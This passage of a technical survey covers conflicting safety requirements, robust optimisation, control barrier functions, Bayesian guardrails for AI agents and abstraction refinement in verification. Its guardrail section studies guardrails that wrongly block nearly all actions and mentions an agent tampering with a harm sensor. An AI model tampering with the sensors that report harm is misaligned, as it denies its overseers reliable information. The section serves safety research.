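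Both ranges must also be correct. If each is a 95 per cent confidence interval, the union bound guarantees only a 90 per cent chance that both contain θ. To keep 95 per cent confidence in the pooled range, each team could use a 97.5 per cent interval, but these wider intervals might bring the conflict back.

An error in either range can harm the patient. If θ is 1.8, the second team was wrong, and a pooled dose of 1.7 milligrams will not work. If θ is 1.1, the first team was wrong, and the same dose is 0.1 milligrams over the safe limit. Without pooling, the apparent conflict would have prevented treatment in both cases. If both teams measured the same thing and their ranges do not overlap, at least one team is wrong. A very narrow overlap is also a reason to take another measurement before relying on it.

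Keeping θ as a shared variable in the power-line calculation required no new evidence, but pooling two teams' ranges adds an assumption, because each requirement then also depends on the other team's data.

### Margins on top of margins

Designs often pass through several teams, and each may add its own safety margin. Suppose a warehouse vehicle normally needs 10 metres to stop and can detect obstacles 15 metres ahead. Separate teams handle sensor delay, load and brake wear. Each finds that errors in its area change the stopping distance with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and adds a margin of 2 metres. The planner receives a stopping distance of 16 metres and reports that the vehicle cannot keep its delivery speed and stop in time.

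If the three errors are independent and normally distributed, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.73 metres, not 3. A margin of two standard deviations is about 3.5 metres, so 13.5 metres is enough. Each team accepted a failure about once in 44 stops, while the 16-metre figure corresponds to about one in 3,800.

If the errors tend to be large together, for example because heavy loads also wear out the brakes, the planner should add the margins, and 16 metres may be right. If all three teams were guarding against the same hazard, such as a wet floor, one margin would cover it. The planner can tell these cases apart only if each team reports its estimate and its margin separately.

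Gorissen and colleagues warn of a hidden margin of this kind in robust optimisation. A designer who wants a requirement to hold with a certain probability may choose an uncertainty set that contains the true values with that probability, then require safety for every value in the set. But the requirement also holds for many values outside the set. Suppose there are ten independent, normally distributed unknowns and the designer wants the requirement to hold with a probability of 50 per cent. The set is then a ball with a radius of about 3.06 standard deviations, and if a linear requirement holds throughout the ball, it fails only about once in 900 cases.

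### Budgets of uncertainty

Ben-Tal's investor got a better guarantee by ruling out a year in which every asset did its worst. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a simple rule of this kind in 2004, which Gorissen and colleagues explain. It applies to a requirement that adds up many errors. Scale the L errors so that each lies between −1 and 1, and guard only against combinations whose sizes add up to at most a budget Γ:

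|ζ₁| + |ζ₂| + … + |ζ_L| ≤ Γ

If the errors are independent and average zero, a requirement designed to withstand Γ of its L errors at their worst fails with a probability of at most exp(−Γ²/(2L)). For 100 errors and a failure limit of 5 per cent, Γ is about 24.5, so the designer guards against about a quarter of the errors instead of all of them. For ten errors Γ is 7.7, a much smaller reduction. If ten requirements with 100 errors each share the 5 per cent limit equally, each gets 0.5 per cent, and its Γ rises to about 33.

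*Reducing conservatism in robust optimization* (Roos and den Hertog, 2020) shows that a budget has no effect in standard robust optimisation if each requirement contains only one of the uncertain quantities. Because "for all" distributes over "and", each requirement must hold on its own for every value the budget allows, and any single quantity may still reach its maximum. A budget therefore makes long sums less conservative, but it does not help with a long list of requirements that each have their own unknown.

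Roos and den Hertog tested their alternative to standard robust optimisation on NETLIB, a library of linear optimisation problems. Their method combines all the constraints into one and limits the worst-case expected total violation. For some problems, guarding fully against 1 per cent errors in the data raised costs by more than 4 per cent, while their method prevented over half of the violation and raised costs by 0.1 per cent. It also gave solutions for problems where the standard robust version had none. However, it allows some violations, so it is better suited to delivery targets than to limits on drug doses.

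### Several barrier functions at once

Control engineers use scores called barrier functions to prove that a machine is safe, and one machine may have to satisfy several of them with the same motors. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) calls the resulting constraints compatible in a given state if at least one input u satisfies all of them. Each constraint has the form cᵢ + dᵢ·u ≥ 0. Under the paper's exact test for compatibility, whenever positive weights make the weighted dᵢ sum to zero, the same weighted sum of the cᵢ must not be negative. For example, u ≥ 1 and u ≤ 0.5 become −1 + u ≥ 0 and 0.5 − u ≥ 0. Adding them with equal weights cancels u and leaves −0.5, so they are incompatible.

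For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) derives explicit inequalities that show when the constraints can be satisfied at the same time. For some arrangements of actuators, a linear program can certify this throughout a region of states.

Even one barrier function becomes many constraints if a planner applies it at every step. In *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC*, Dokania and Nakka (2026) apply it only to the last state of the plan and require the earlier states only to avoid the obstacles. In simulations of a wheeled robot, this reduced the number of starting points with no solution by a factor of 1.7 to 2.7. They prove that, with an exact model and no disturbances, if a plan exists at the start, one will exist at every later step.

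Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, study drones that must stay within radio range of several partners. For each link, h is the distance left before contact breaks, and their rule is

h″ + 2h′ + h ≥ 0

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and h″ is the rate at which h′ changes. The rule can demand more than physics does. A drone with 25 metres left that is moving away at 15 metres per second must brake at 5 metres per second squared, although 4.5 would stop it in time.

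In one simulated case, a drone flies away from two stations that are 200 metres apart. It can brake along two axes to slow down relative to one station, but the sideways part of this braking works against slowing down relative to the other. The ordinary controller chooses the permitted command closest to the one the task calls for. Half a second later, the drone could still have satisfied either station's rule alone with 0.15 to 0.34 metres per second squared to spare, but it fell 0.19 metres per second squared short of satisfying both at once.

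Yang and He's controller calculates the largest margin by which a single permitted command can satisfy every rule. It then compares nine commands, predicts the margin half a second ahead for each, and picks the one closest to the ordinary command that keeps the margin above a set level. If none of them keeps it above that level, the controller picks the command with the largest margin. In the two-station case, this left a margin of 1.46 metres per second squared.

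They also simulated four drones linking two stations to a ship about 1.2 kilometres away, with a range limit of 850 metres for each link:

| Task | Ordinary controller | Controller that looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ship 10 per cent closer | Completed 20 of 20 runs | Completed 20 of 20 runs |
| Ship at full distance | Completed 0 of 20 runs | Completed 20 of 20 runs |

At full distance, the ordinary controller ran out of permitted commands after about 32 seconds, when the critical link was only 825 to 832 metres long. The task was feasible from every starting point, because the other controller completed it without breaking any rule.

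The 20 runs are close to one test repeated 20 times, because their starting positions differed by at most 2 metres in each direction and their speeds by at most 0.2 metres per second. Yang and He also tried only one difficult distance and simulated no wind or other disturbances.

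## Cautious guardrails that reject almost every action of an AI agent

An AI agent can also run out of permitted actions when it has only one safety rule. This happens if the program that checks its actions rejects any that would break the rule under even one theory of the world that the evidence has not ruled out.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes safety tests as spot checks and proposes a guardrail, a program that estimates the risk of each action just before the AI takes it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues work out how to estimate that risk when nobody knows which theory of the world is true.

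The problem resembles a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and a majority vote may go against that member. If the committee always adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, it never underestimates the risk.

### How the guardrail works

Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail weighs them. Each theory τ starts with a weight P(τ), called its prior. After the system has seen data D, the weight becomes

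P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(D | τ) is the probability of the data if τ is true. Theories that made the data likely gain weight at the expense of the others.

The guardrail then ranks the theories by weight, p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and keeps the n-th theory if

pₙ ≥ α (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose four theories have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. With α = 0.2 the guardrail keeps the top two, with α = 0.1 the top three, and with α = 0.04 all four. With α = 1 it keeps only the most likely theory.

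The guardrail blocks an action if, under at least one of the theories it has kept, the probability of harm exceeds a threshold C.

Let p* be the prior weight of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α < δp*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set forever. As long as it stays, the true risk of an action is never higher than the guardrail's estimate. This holds because the data come from the true theory, so its weight is unlikely to fall far below its starting value. For example, the chance that it ever falls below a twentieth of that value is at most one in twenty.

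The result covers every moment and every action at once, and it does not require independent observations. It does require that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero, that the system calculates the weights exactly, and that each theory gives a probability of harm. It limits the risk of each action separately, so an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent risk, has a 93 per cent chance of causing harm at least once.

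### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a "bandit", a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, some of which are valuable, but the agent does not know which. The reward for pulling an arm is the number of valuable features it has, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each feature is either valuable or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories about which ones are valuable, all with the same prior weight.

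If a payout exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the average payout of the best arm in a typical episode, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The agent picks arms at random but favours those it expects to pay well. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and also ends if the guardrail rejects all ten arms. The team ran 10,000 episodes with each of several guardrails:

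| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Worst plausible theory, α near 0 | Rejected almost every action, with few explosions and little reward, even when C was fairly high |
| Worst plausible theory, α near 1 | Rarely rejected an action, with frequent explosions |
| Average over all theories | No explosions when C was small, frequent ones when it was larger |
| True theory, which a real system would not know | Almost no explosions when C was small, many at C = 0.1 |

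With middling values of α, the worst-case guardrail performed much like the average.

In a separate test, an agent pulled arms at random, with no guardrail blocking its actions and no explosions. With large α, the guardrail's estimate was at or above the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 50 per cent, the estimate was usually too low. The overestimates came from less dangerous arms, so the overall figure was good despite underestimates for the more dangerous arms, where errors matter most.

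### Why the rejections are spurious

The guardrail's behaviour on the first pull can be calculated from the experiment's setup. The explosion limit is about 4.1 units. Before the agent has pulled any arm, all the theories have equal weight, so an α below 1/1,024 keeps them all, including the theory that all ten features are valuable. Under that theory, an arm with three features has a 13 per cent chance of exploding. With C = 0.1, the guardrail therefore allows only arms with two features or fewer. In 57 per cent of episodes there is no such arm, so the guardrail blocks every arm before the agent has learned anything.

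Yet in about 97 per cent of episodes, at least one arm has a true risk below 10 per cent. In more than half of all episodes, the guardrail finds no acceptable arm although one exists. This is a statistical form of spurious infeasibility, because no action is safe under one candidate theory, but a different theory is true in most of these episodes.

Part of the conflict between reward and safety is real, because the highest-reward arms tend to explode. The reward lost under a guardrail that uses the true theory measures this part. Any further loss at the same threshold comes from uncertainty about which theory is true.

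In this example, the prior weight of the true theory is 1/1,024. The theorem therefore gives a 95 per cent guarantee only if α is below about 0.00005, and no guarantee if α is above 1/1,024. At any α low enough for a guarantee, the guardrail often blocks all ten arms on the first pull.

### How evidence shrinks the set

If the agent can keep pulling arms, the set shrinks quickly. Suppose a false theory and the true one predict payouts for an arm that differ by one unit. Each pull of that arm typically multiplies the true theory's advantage by about 1.65, so a false theory that started equal to the true one drops out of the set after about 20 pulls, even at α = 0.00005.

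The size of the set also has an upper limit, which depends on p₁, the weight of the leading theory:

number of theories ≤ 1 + ln(1/p₁) / ln(1/(1 − α))

With α = 0.1, the set holds at most seven theories when the leading theory has a weight of 0.5, at most two at 0.9, and only one at 0.99.

However, an agent that is not allowed to act cannot gather this evidence itself. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would supply data without requiring the agent to take risks.

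Evidence also cannot distinguish between theories that predict the same observations. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the harm variable records whether harm occurred in one theory, and whether a sensor reported harm in another. While the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both, so it can block a first attempt to tamper with the sensor. With a larger α, it might drop the theory under which tampering is harmful, so some of the caution is worth keeping.

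The first open problem they list is how to limit overcaution. They point out that some simple theories may fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still class harmless actions as harmful.

### Averaging over theories

Bengio's later work at the nonprofit LawZero relies on averaging over theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. It would consider many competing explanations, because a system that commits to one can be both wrong and overconfident. LawZero's *Research* page lists guardrails for AI agents among the expected uses of Scientist AI.

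Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe such a guardrail. It compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer:

increase = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold)

Here logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. The paper also calls this limit α, but it is unrelated to the α that selects plausible theories.

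The probabilities approximate an average over all theories, weighted by the evidence. Before the first pull in the bandit, an arm with four features has a 7 per cent risk under this average and a 45 per cent risk under the worst theory. With C = 0.1, a guardrail that uses the average would allow at least one arm in 99 per cent of episodes. But if the worst theory is true, the real risk of the four-feature arm is more than six times the estimate.

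Measuring how much an action increases risk removes another source of false conflicts. Suppose the probability of some harm is 15 per cent whatever the system does. A guardrail with a fixed threshold of 10 per cent blocks every action, including harmless ones. The 2026 guardrail measures the increase instead, so it allows actions that leave the risk unchanged.

This comparison treats withholding as the safe choice, and Bengio and colleagues (2026) say that cases where withholding is risky need separate analysis. Dalrymple and colleagues point to self-driving cars, whose controllers cannot simply switch off while the car is moving. They call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. If a guardrail rejects every action, the system's safety depends on that backup.

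Small increases can also add up. If 100 answers each raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by 0.05, and the effects add, the odds become about 148 times higher. The 2026 paper therefore also assumes that the guardrail, working with exact probabilities, would keep the total increase within a second limit. It suggests dividing this limit among the answers, which could make the guardrail too cautious again, as splitting a limit on failure does.

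The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training produces a predictor whose errors let harmful answers through. Its bound on the probability of this is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors with similar overall error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Neither number can be calculated directly in practice, so the theorem does not yet give a bound for any real system.

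In the paper's illustration, harm requires 10,000 separate misjudgements, and 1% of predictors make any given one. If the misjudgements are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem itself does not assume independence. A predictor that misunderstands one kind of harm might make many of the misjudgements together, and the share would then be far larger.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes the paper's argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". The argument does not cover honest one-off mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents built on the predictor. The paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions but does not measure how often the guardrail would withhold harmless answers.

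### Theories about human society

An agent that advises a government or runs a business needs theories about how people behave. No one can list all of these theories, as is possible for the 1,024 in the bandit, and the theorem gives no guarantee if the list omits the true one.

Even if the list contains the true theory, the guarantee can require a very small α when that theory is complicated. The Scientist AI proposal gives more prior weight to simpler theories, such as those with shorter descriptions. If each extra yes-or-no detail halves a theory's prior weight, a theory that needs 100 of them starts at about 10⁻³⁰. If that theory is true, a 95 per cent guarantee requires an α of about 4 × 10⁻³².

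Even this is manageable if the theories make different predictions about things the system can observe. At the rate in the bandit example, about 145 informative observations would remove a false theory that started out as probable as the true one.

Guardrails have difficulty with actions that nobody has tried. Suppose two theories make the same predictions about every past public health campaign, but only one predicts that a new kind of message would cause a panic. No amount of data from past campaigns can change the theories' relative weights. The worst-case guardrail blocks the message unless the theory that predicts panic started with a very low weight. An averaging guardrail may allow it, but its estimate then depends heavily on the prior. A small trial could supply evidence, though people may react differently when a message reaches millions.

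Such bounds are therefore most likely to be useful for actions that resemble many earlier ones, and least likely to be useful for unprecedented actions by a powerful AI, which are the main concern of the guaranteed safe AI proposal.

### The dispute over useful guarantees

An upper bound of 100 per cent on the probability of harm is sound but uninformative. People have disputed whether guaranteed safe AI can give more informative bounds in complex settings since the proposal appeared. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the proposal, names two main critiques. One is a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and the other is an essay by Andrew Dickson, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

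One critic commenting on the post calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be anything but empty, or that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. In another comment, a critic asks how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and what share of economically valuable work would be left if AI were used only for tasks where verification works.

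Dickson argues that supporters expect proofs of a zero failure rate for complex AI systems in the physical world. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the proposal allows requirements that limit the probability of harm. The reply corrects Dickson's description of the proposal but does not show that the limit would be low enough to be useful.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They replied, in part, that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. This keeps the guarantee accurate but may make it very weak. Under their formula for a model that may be wrong at each step, an error rate of 0.001 leaves less than 1 per cent confidence over 5,000 steps.

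Another reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not tighten the resulting bound.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably could be dangerous only in a world predictable enough to model. But a safety bound requires much more of the model than planning does, because the bound has to cover everything that might happen, while a planner needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way.

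Giving each person a set of possible behaviours can in principle account for human psychology, because a large enough set includes whatever the person actually does. Stronger models would cover the engineered parts of the system. Critics doubt that any useful policy would be safe for every combination of behaviours. For example, if each of 20 people might panic at any moment, the verifier must allow for all 20 panicking at once.

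Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring a system while it runs, in case the world model is wrong. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can reveal when it is not. The critic who used the word "risible" likes the idea of monitoring but goes too far in saying that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

The two sides agree most about narrow applications. Dalrymple and colleagues list computers that no one can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. One commenter broadly agrees with the critics and considers most of the proposal immature, but thinks it could help with software security. The Safeguarded AI programme's shift towards cybersecurity is consistent with this.

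## Refining the model with the help of counterexamples

A guardrail that is too cautious because nobody knows which theory is true needs new evidence, but a model that is too cautious because it groups states together can usually be fixed using the detailed description it was built from. Its makers can check against that description whether the real system could do what the model did and, if not, make the model more exact at that point. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automates this work.

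*Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, presents the method, which they developed to check chip designs. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003) adds the full proofs. Robert Kurshan had already used counterexamples to refine models in 1994, but his method had to include a variable in full or leave it out. The newer method can include only part of the information about a variable, which keeps the models smaller.

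### The loop

The method has four steps:

1. Group the real states into a coarse abstraction.
2. Check the requirement in the abstraction. If it holds there, it holds in the real system, and the search ends.
3. If the check produces a counterexample, replay it on the detailed design. If the replay succeeds, the fault is real, and the search ends.
4. If the replay fails, split the group of states where it failed and return to step 2.

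For the first abstraction, the tool groups two states together if every condition in the requirement and in the program's branches has the same truth value in both. Suppose a program has variables x and y, each 0, 1 or 2, and the only conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2. The nine combinations then form five groups. For example, "both 0" and "both 1" share a group because x = y is true in each and the other two conditions are false.

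To replay a counterexample that passes through the groups G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ, the tool calculates a set of real states for each:

S₁ = G₁ ∩ I

Sᵢ = Post(Sᵢ₋₁) ∩ Gᵢ

Here I is the set of possible starting states, and Post(S) contains every state the real system can reach in one step from a state in S. Each Sᵢ therefore contains the real states the system could be in after following the counterexample that far. The counterexample is real exactly when none of these sets is empty. A policy with a poor gauge can use the same calculation to track the possible levels of its tank.

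In an example from Clarke and colleagues, the abstraction puts a system's twelve states into four groups of three, and the counterexample runs through the groups in order. Replaying it on the real system gives the reachable states at each step: S₁ = {1, 2, 3}, S₂ = {4, 5, 6}, S₃ = {9} and S₄ = ∅. The real system can enter the third group only at state 9, which has no step to the fourth group. The abstraction contained such a step because state 7 has one, but the real system cannot reach state 7 by this route. The counterexample disappears once the tool puts states 7 and 9 in different groups. State 8 can go with either of them because it cannot be reached by this route and has no step to the fourth group.

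Only an endless run can break a requirement that something must keep happening. Clarke and colleagues use the example of a traffic light that must turn red again and again. If the abstraction merges green and yellow into a single state, "go", the light can stay in "go" forever. The tool can check such a counterexample with a finite replay. If the smallest group in the loop contains m real states, replaying the loop m + 1 times is enough, because a run that completes the replay must visit one of those states twice and can then repeat the stretch between the two visits forever. Here m is 2, so the tool replays red followed by three rounds of "go". The sets of real states the light can reach at each step are {red}, {green}, {yellow} and ∅. The last set is empty, so the counterexample is spurious, and the tool separates green from yellow.

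### Choosing where to split

Smaller models are quicker to check, so the tool should add as few groups as possible. This would be easy if a group could contain any set of states. However, to save memory, the tool builds groups by dividing the values of separate variables (or small clusters of variables), so a new division of one variable's values cuts across the whole block. In one example, a block containing three values of each of two variables can be correctly refined into either six groups or four.

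Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the smallest refinement is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from states like state 8, which can go on either side. Without such states, there is a single best refinement, and the tool can find it quickly. If there are any, the tool treats them all like state 7, which always removes the counterexample but may create more groups than necessary.

Software verifiers often choose their splits by Craig interpolation, which *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) explains. If the program cannot follow the path the model found, a solver can prove this and extract a statement for each step from the proof. Each statement is true of every state the program could have reached by that step, and it contradicts the rest of the path. The verifier then groups states by whether these statements hold. This removes every false error path of that length, but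 paths of other lengths may need further rounds.

### The Fujitsu design

Clarke and colleagues tested their tool on a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. The company's engineers had cut its description by hand from about 61,500 lines to about 10,600. The reduced design still had about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells), and so up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states. Two of the best model checkers of the time failed on it, including one to which the team had added a method for removing irrelevant variables. Their tool simplified 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, refined its abstraction three times and found a fault that nobody had noticed.

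The Fujitsu test is a single case, and the engineers had already done much of the simplification. On seven smaller designs, the tool was between 1.2 and 41 times as fast as the stronger of the two competitors.

A replay is only as accurate as the detailed model it runs on. A chip's design file describes its logic exactly, but no comparable description exists of how a town uses water. If the detailed model of the water tower lets consumers draw 350 litres an hour all day, the day on which every policy fails also replays on that model, and the tool reports a real conflict. Splitting cannot remove this conflict, so the modeller has to add a fact about the town, such as a limit on daily demand.

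### When the counterexample is a strategy

One bad run cannot show that requirements conflict, because a different policy might have avoided it. Showing that no policy works requires a counterstrategy, which specifies how the environment responds to everything the policy might do. *Counterexample-guided Control* (Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, 2003) extends CEGAR to use counterstrategies as counterexamples. The method reduces to ordinary CEGAR when the policy has no choices to make.

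Dahrendorf (2008) explains in *Summary* that a counterstrategy is a tree when the requirements forbid something. The tree has a branch for every action available to the policy at each of its moves, but needs only one reply wherever the environment moves. Every branch ends with the policy breaking a requirement, which may differ from branch to branch.

The tool tests the tree from the ends back to the root. For each point in the tree, it calculates W, the set of real states from which the rest of the plan would work:

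- At the end of a branch, W is the whole group.
- Where the environment moves, W contains the states that have a step into the next W.
- Where the policy moves, W contains only the states from which the plan has a working reply to every available action.

If W at the root contains at least one state, the conflict is real. If W is empty, the tool splits the groups in the tree, separating the states from which the plan would have worked from those where it would not.

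### Refining the tank model

The loop can remove the false conflict in the tank model, which groups levels 1 to 8 together. In that model, the environment's counterstrategy is to respond to a fill with an overflow and to a drain with a dry tank.

In the real tank, filling causes an overflow only from level 8, and draining empties the tank only from level 1. The plan needs both replies to work from the same level, so

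W = {8} ∩ {1} = ∅

and the conflict is spurious. If the tank starts at level 4, for example, neither reply is possible. The tool now splits off the two levels that made the replies possible, which leaves the groups {1}, {2, …, 7} and {8}. In the new model, the policy can fill at level 1, drain at level 8 and do either in between. From the middle group, one step leads at most to level 1 or level 8, where the policy can still turn back. The verifier finds this policy and reports that the requirements are compatible.

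If the tank could hold only one allowed level, both replies would work from that level. W would contain it, and the conflict would be real.

The split into 1–4 and 5–8 also removes the conflict and needs one fewer group. The loop did not find it because it separates only the states that the failed plan depended on.

Some conflicts take several rounds to remove. Suppose the pump must repeat each action once before it can switch, much as the HYDAC oil pump must wait two seconds between switches. The first round splits off levels 1 and 8 as before, but the next model has a longer counterexample. If the policy fills from the middle group, the level can rise to 8, and the compulsory second fill then makes the tank overflow. If the policy drains, the level can fall to 1, and the second drain then empties the tank. In the real tank, the overflow can happen only from level 7 and the emptying only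 from level 2. No level allows both, so W is empty again, and the tool splits off 2 and 7. The policy can now fill at levels 1 and 2, drain at 7 and 8, and do either from 3 to 6, and the tank stays within its limits.

### Games with chance

Chatterjee and colleagues extended the method to their games with random steps and average rewards. In these games, both sides have a best strategy that depends only on the current state and involves no random choices, so a counterstrategy is a finite list with one move for each of the environment's groups.

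The tool can split a group of states if their moves or rewards differ. Their moves differ when only some of the environment's states can make the listed move, or when some of the policy's states have a better move than the model allowed.

In the eleven-state game described earlier, the policy had to secure an average of 0.5, but the coarse model guaranteed only 0.15. After the tool split one group by reward, the guarantee rose to 0.25. The tool then found that the environment's new move was unavailable in some states of another group, and splitting that group raised the guarantee to 0.6. The search stopped there because 0.6 met the requirement, although the real game allows 0.7. A requirement of 0.65 would have needed more refinement.

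### Refinement and missing information

A refined model must not give the policy information that its sensors cannot supply. *Abstraction Refinement for Games with Incomplete Information* (Dimitrova and Finkbeiner, 2008) adapts CEGAR to games in which the policy observes only part of the state, so the tool has to track what can be inferred from the policy's observations.

In the dose example, every dose fails for some patient, but each patient has a dose that works. A tool that ignored the doctor's lack of information would therefore wrongly classify the counterstrategy as spurious and choose each patient's dose by sensitivity, which the doctor cannot know without a blood test.

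### When the loop never ends

If a system has finitely many states, the loop always ends, because every round splits at least one group and the model can have at most one group for each real state. Dahrendorf adds that the loop also ends for some infinite systems, in which the states fall into finitely many classes and states in the same class behave alike. For other infinite systems it may run forever.

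A counter with no upper limit is enough to cause this. Suppose customers join a queue one at a time until the doors close, and a clerk then serves one customer at each step. The queue must eventually be empty. The clerk's obvious policy is to keep serving.

The first model groups queue lengths into "empty" and "1 or more". In its counterexample, one customer joins, the doors close, the clerk serves someone, and the queue still has "1 or more". The replay fails because the real queue would be empty, so the tool gives length 1 its own group. In the next counterexample, two customers join, and after the clerk serves one, the queue still has "2 or more". The tool separates length 2, then length 3, and so on. Every counterexample is spurious and every split is correct, but the model always has a last group in which the environment can keep the queue nonempty forever.

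If the room held at most 50 people, the tool would finish after at most 50 such splits. Without a limit, it would have to use the fact that a whole number cannot keep decreasing forever without going below zero.

### Adding facts about termination

Azzopardi, Di Stefano and colleagues built a tool that adds such facts automatically (*Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas*, 2025). LTL (linear temporal logic) is a language for stating requirements about time, with terms such as "always" and "eventually". No algorithm can solve every synthesis problem of this kind when the variables are unbounded, so the tool may run forever on some of them.

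One example is an elevator in a building with no top floor. While the door is open, the environment can move the target up or down any number of times. Once the door closes, the policy can move the elevator one floor at a time. The elevator must reach its target repeatedly and must never move with the door open. The designers assume that the door keeps opening and closing.

The first model records only whether the elevator is below, at or above its target, and no policy succeeds in it. In the counterstrategy, the target moves up one floor, and the elevator climbs one floor but is still below the target. The replay fails because the real elevator has reached the target by then. The tool could use interpolation to add the condition "the target is at most one floor above", but if it only did this, it would keep adding similar conditions for more floors forever.

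The tool therefore also looks for repeated behaviour in the failed counterstrategy. Here it finds a small program that moves the elevator up one floor at a time as long as it is below its target. CPAchecker, an existing verifier, proves that this program terminates, so the tool can add a condition to the model that the elevator cannot stay in this pattern forever unless it stops moving. After doing the same for the downward direction, the tool finds a policy.

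A more general rule makes even these rounds unnecessary. Take any quantity t that the requirements mention, such as the elevator's floor minus its target, and divide its possible values into intervals. For the elevator, these are −1 or less, 0, 1, and 2 or more. The tool then adds the assumption

t falls infinitely often ⟹ t rises infinitely often, or t is in its lowest interval infinitely often

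and the same with "rises" and "falls" exchanged and "highest" for "lowest". The rule holds for whole numbers because each fall is at least 1. If t stops rising but keeps falling, it must eventually pass below every limit. The rule could fail for fractions, because t could fall by a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and never fall by 1 in total. The tool's rule therefore requires a minimum size for each change.

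With this rule, the environment in the model can no longer hold a climbing elevator below its target forever, and the tool finds a policy on the first attempt. The test that Peper and colleagues use before deleting a self-loop would not work here because it needs a fixed limit on the number of steps, and the elevator's target can be any distance away.

Azzopardi and colleagues compared their tool with earlier ones on 81 problems, including robot missions, job scheduling and data buffering. All but one of the problems came from earlier work, and each tool had 20 minutes per problem. They counted a problem as solved if the tool produced either a policy or a counterstrategy.

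| Tool | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Azzopardi and colleagues, with the rule about rising and falling values | 61 |
| Best earlier tool | 36 |
| Azzopardi and colleagues, without the rule | 31 |

The rule therefore accounts for about half the tool's successes, and without it the tool did slightly worse than its best competitor. The tool's lead is smaller on the easier question of whether a policy exists, which the best earlier tool answered for 54 problems.

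The team also wrote 15 problems with requirements too complex for the other tools. Their tool solved 12 of these with the rule and 10 without it. It solved the elevator problem in 2.5 seconds with the rule and 15.9 seconds without it. In one problem, a value could rise and fall infinitely often by unequal amounts. The rule permits this, so the tool also needed a termination proof for a specific loop.

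Some of the failures concern real conflicts. In the robot-repair problem, no policy can succeed, but the environment has no finite plan in the form the tool uses that proves this, so the search never ends. None of the other tools solved the problem either. When the team swapped the two sides, so that the environment's goal became the policy's goal, their tool found a winning strategy. They are working on automating this swap.

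Heim and Dimitrova (2026), in *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)*, work on the infinite game directly instead of refining a finite model. They calculate the set of states from which the policy can force a win, using termination arguments to cover infinitely many steps at once. One of their examples resembles unpacking a pile of crates. The policy removes one item at a time, and when a crate is empty, the environment decides how many items the next one contains. Nobody can say in advance how many steps this will take, but it must end, because at every step either the number of crates falls, or it stays the same and the number of items in the open crate falls. They report that existing tools for these games failed on the example because they had too many possible arguments to search. Their method builds complicated arguments from simple ones and reuses them.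 In a second example, this turned each of 200 nearly identical calculations into a single step.

### Refinements proposed by language models

Language models can also propose refinements, but only some proposals need proof. A proposal to split a group does not, because the tool recalculates the steps between the new groups from the real system. The model therefore remains an over-approximation, and a useless split only wastes time. A proposed fact, such as "this queue always empties", does need proof because it removes behaviour from the model. If the fact is false, for example because customers can keep arriving, the verifier may approve an unsafe policy. Azzopardi and colleagues use no language model, but their tool similarly adds a condition about a loop only once it has a proof that the loop terminates.

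Much of the work with language models concerns loop invariants. An invariant is a statement that remains true however often a program repeats a loop, and it proves the program safe if it meets three conditions:

- It is true when the loop starts.
- If it is true before a pass through the loop, it is true afterwards.
- It is false in every unsafe state.

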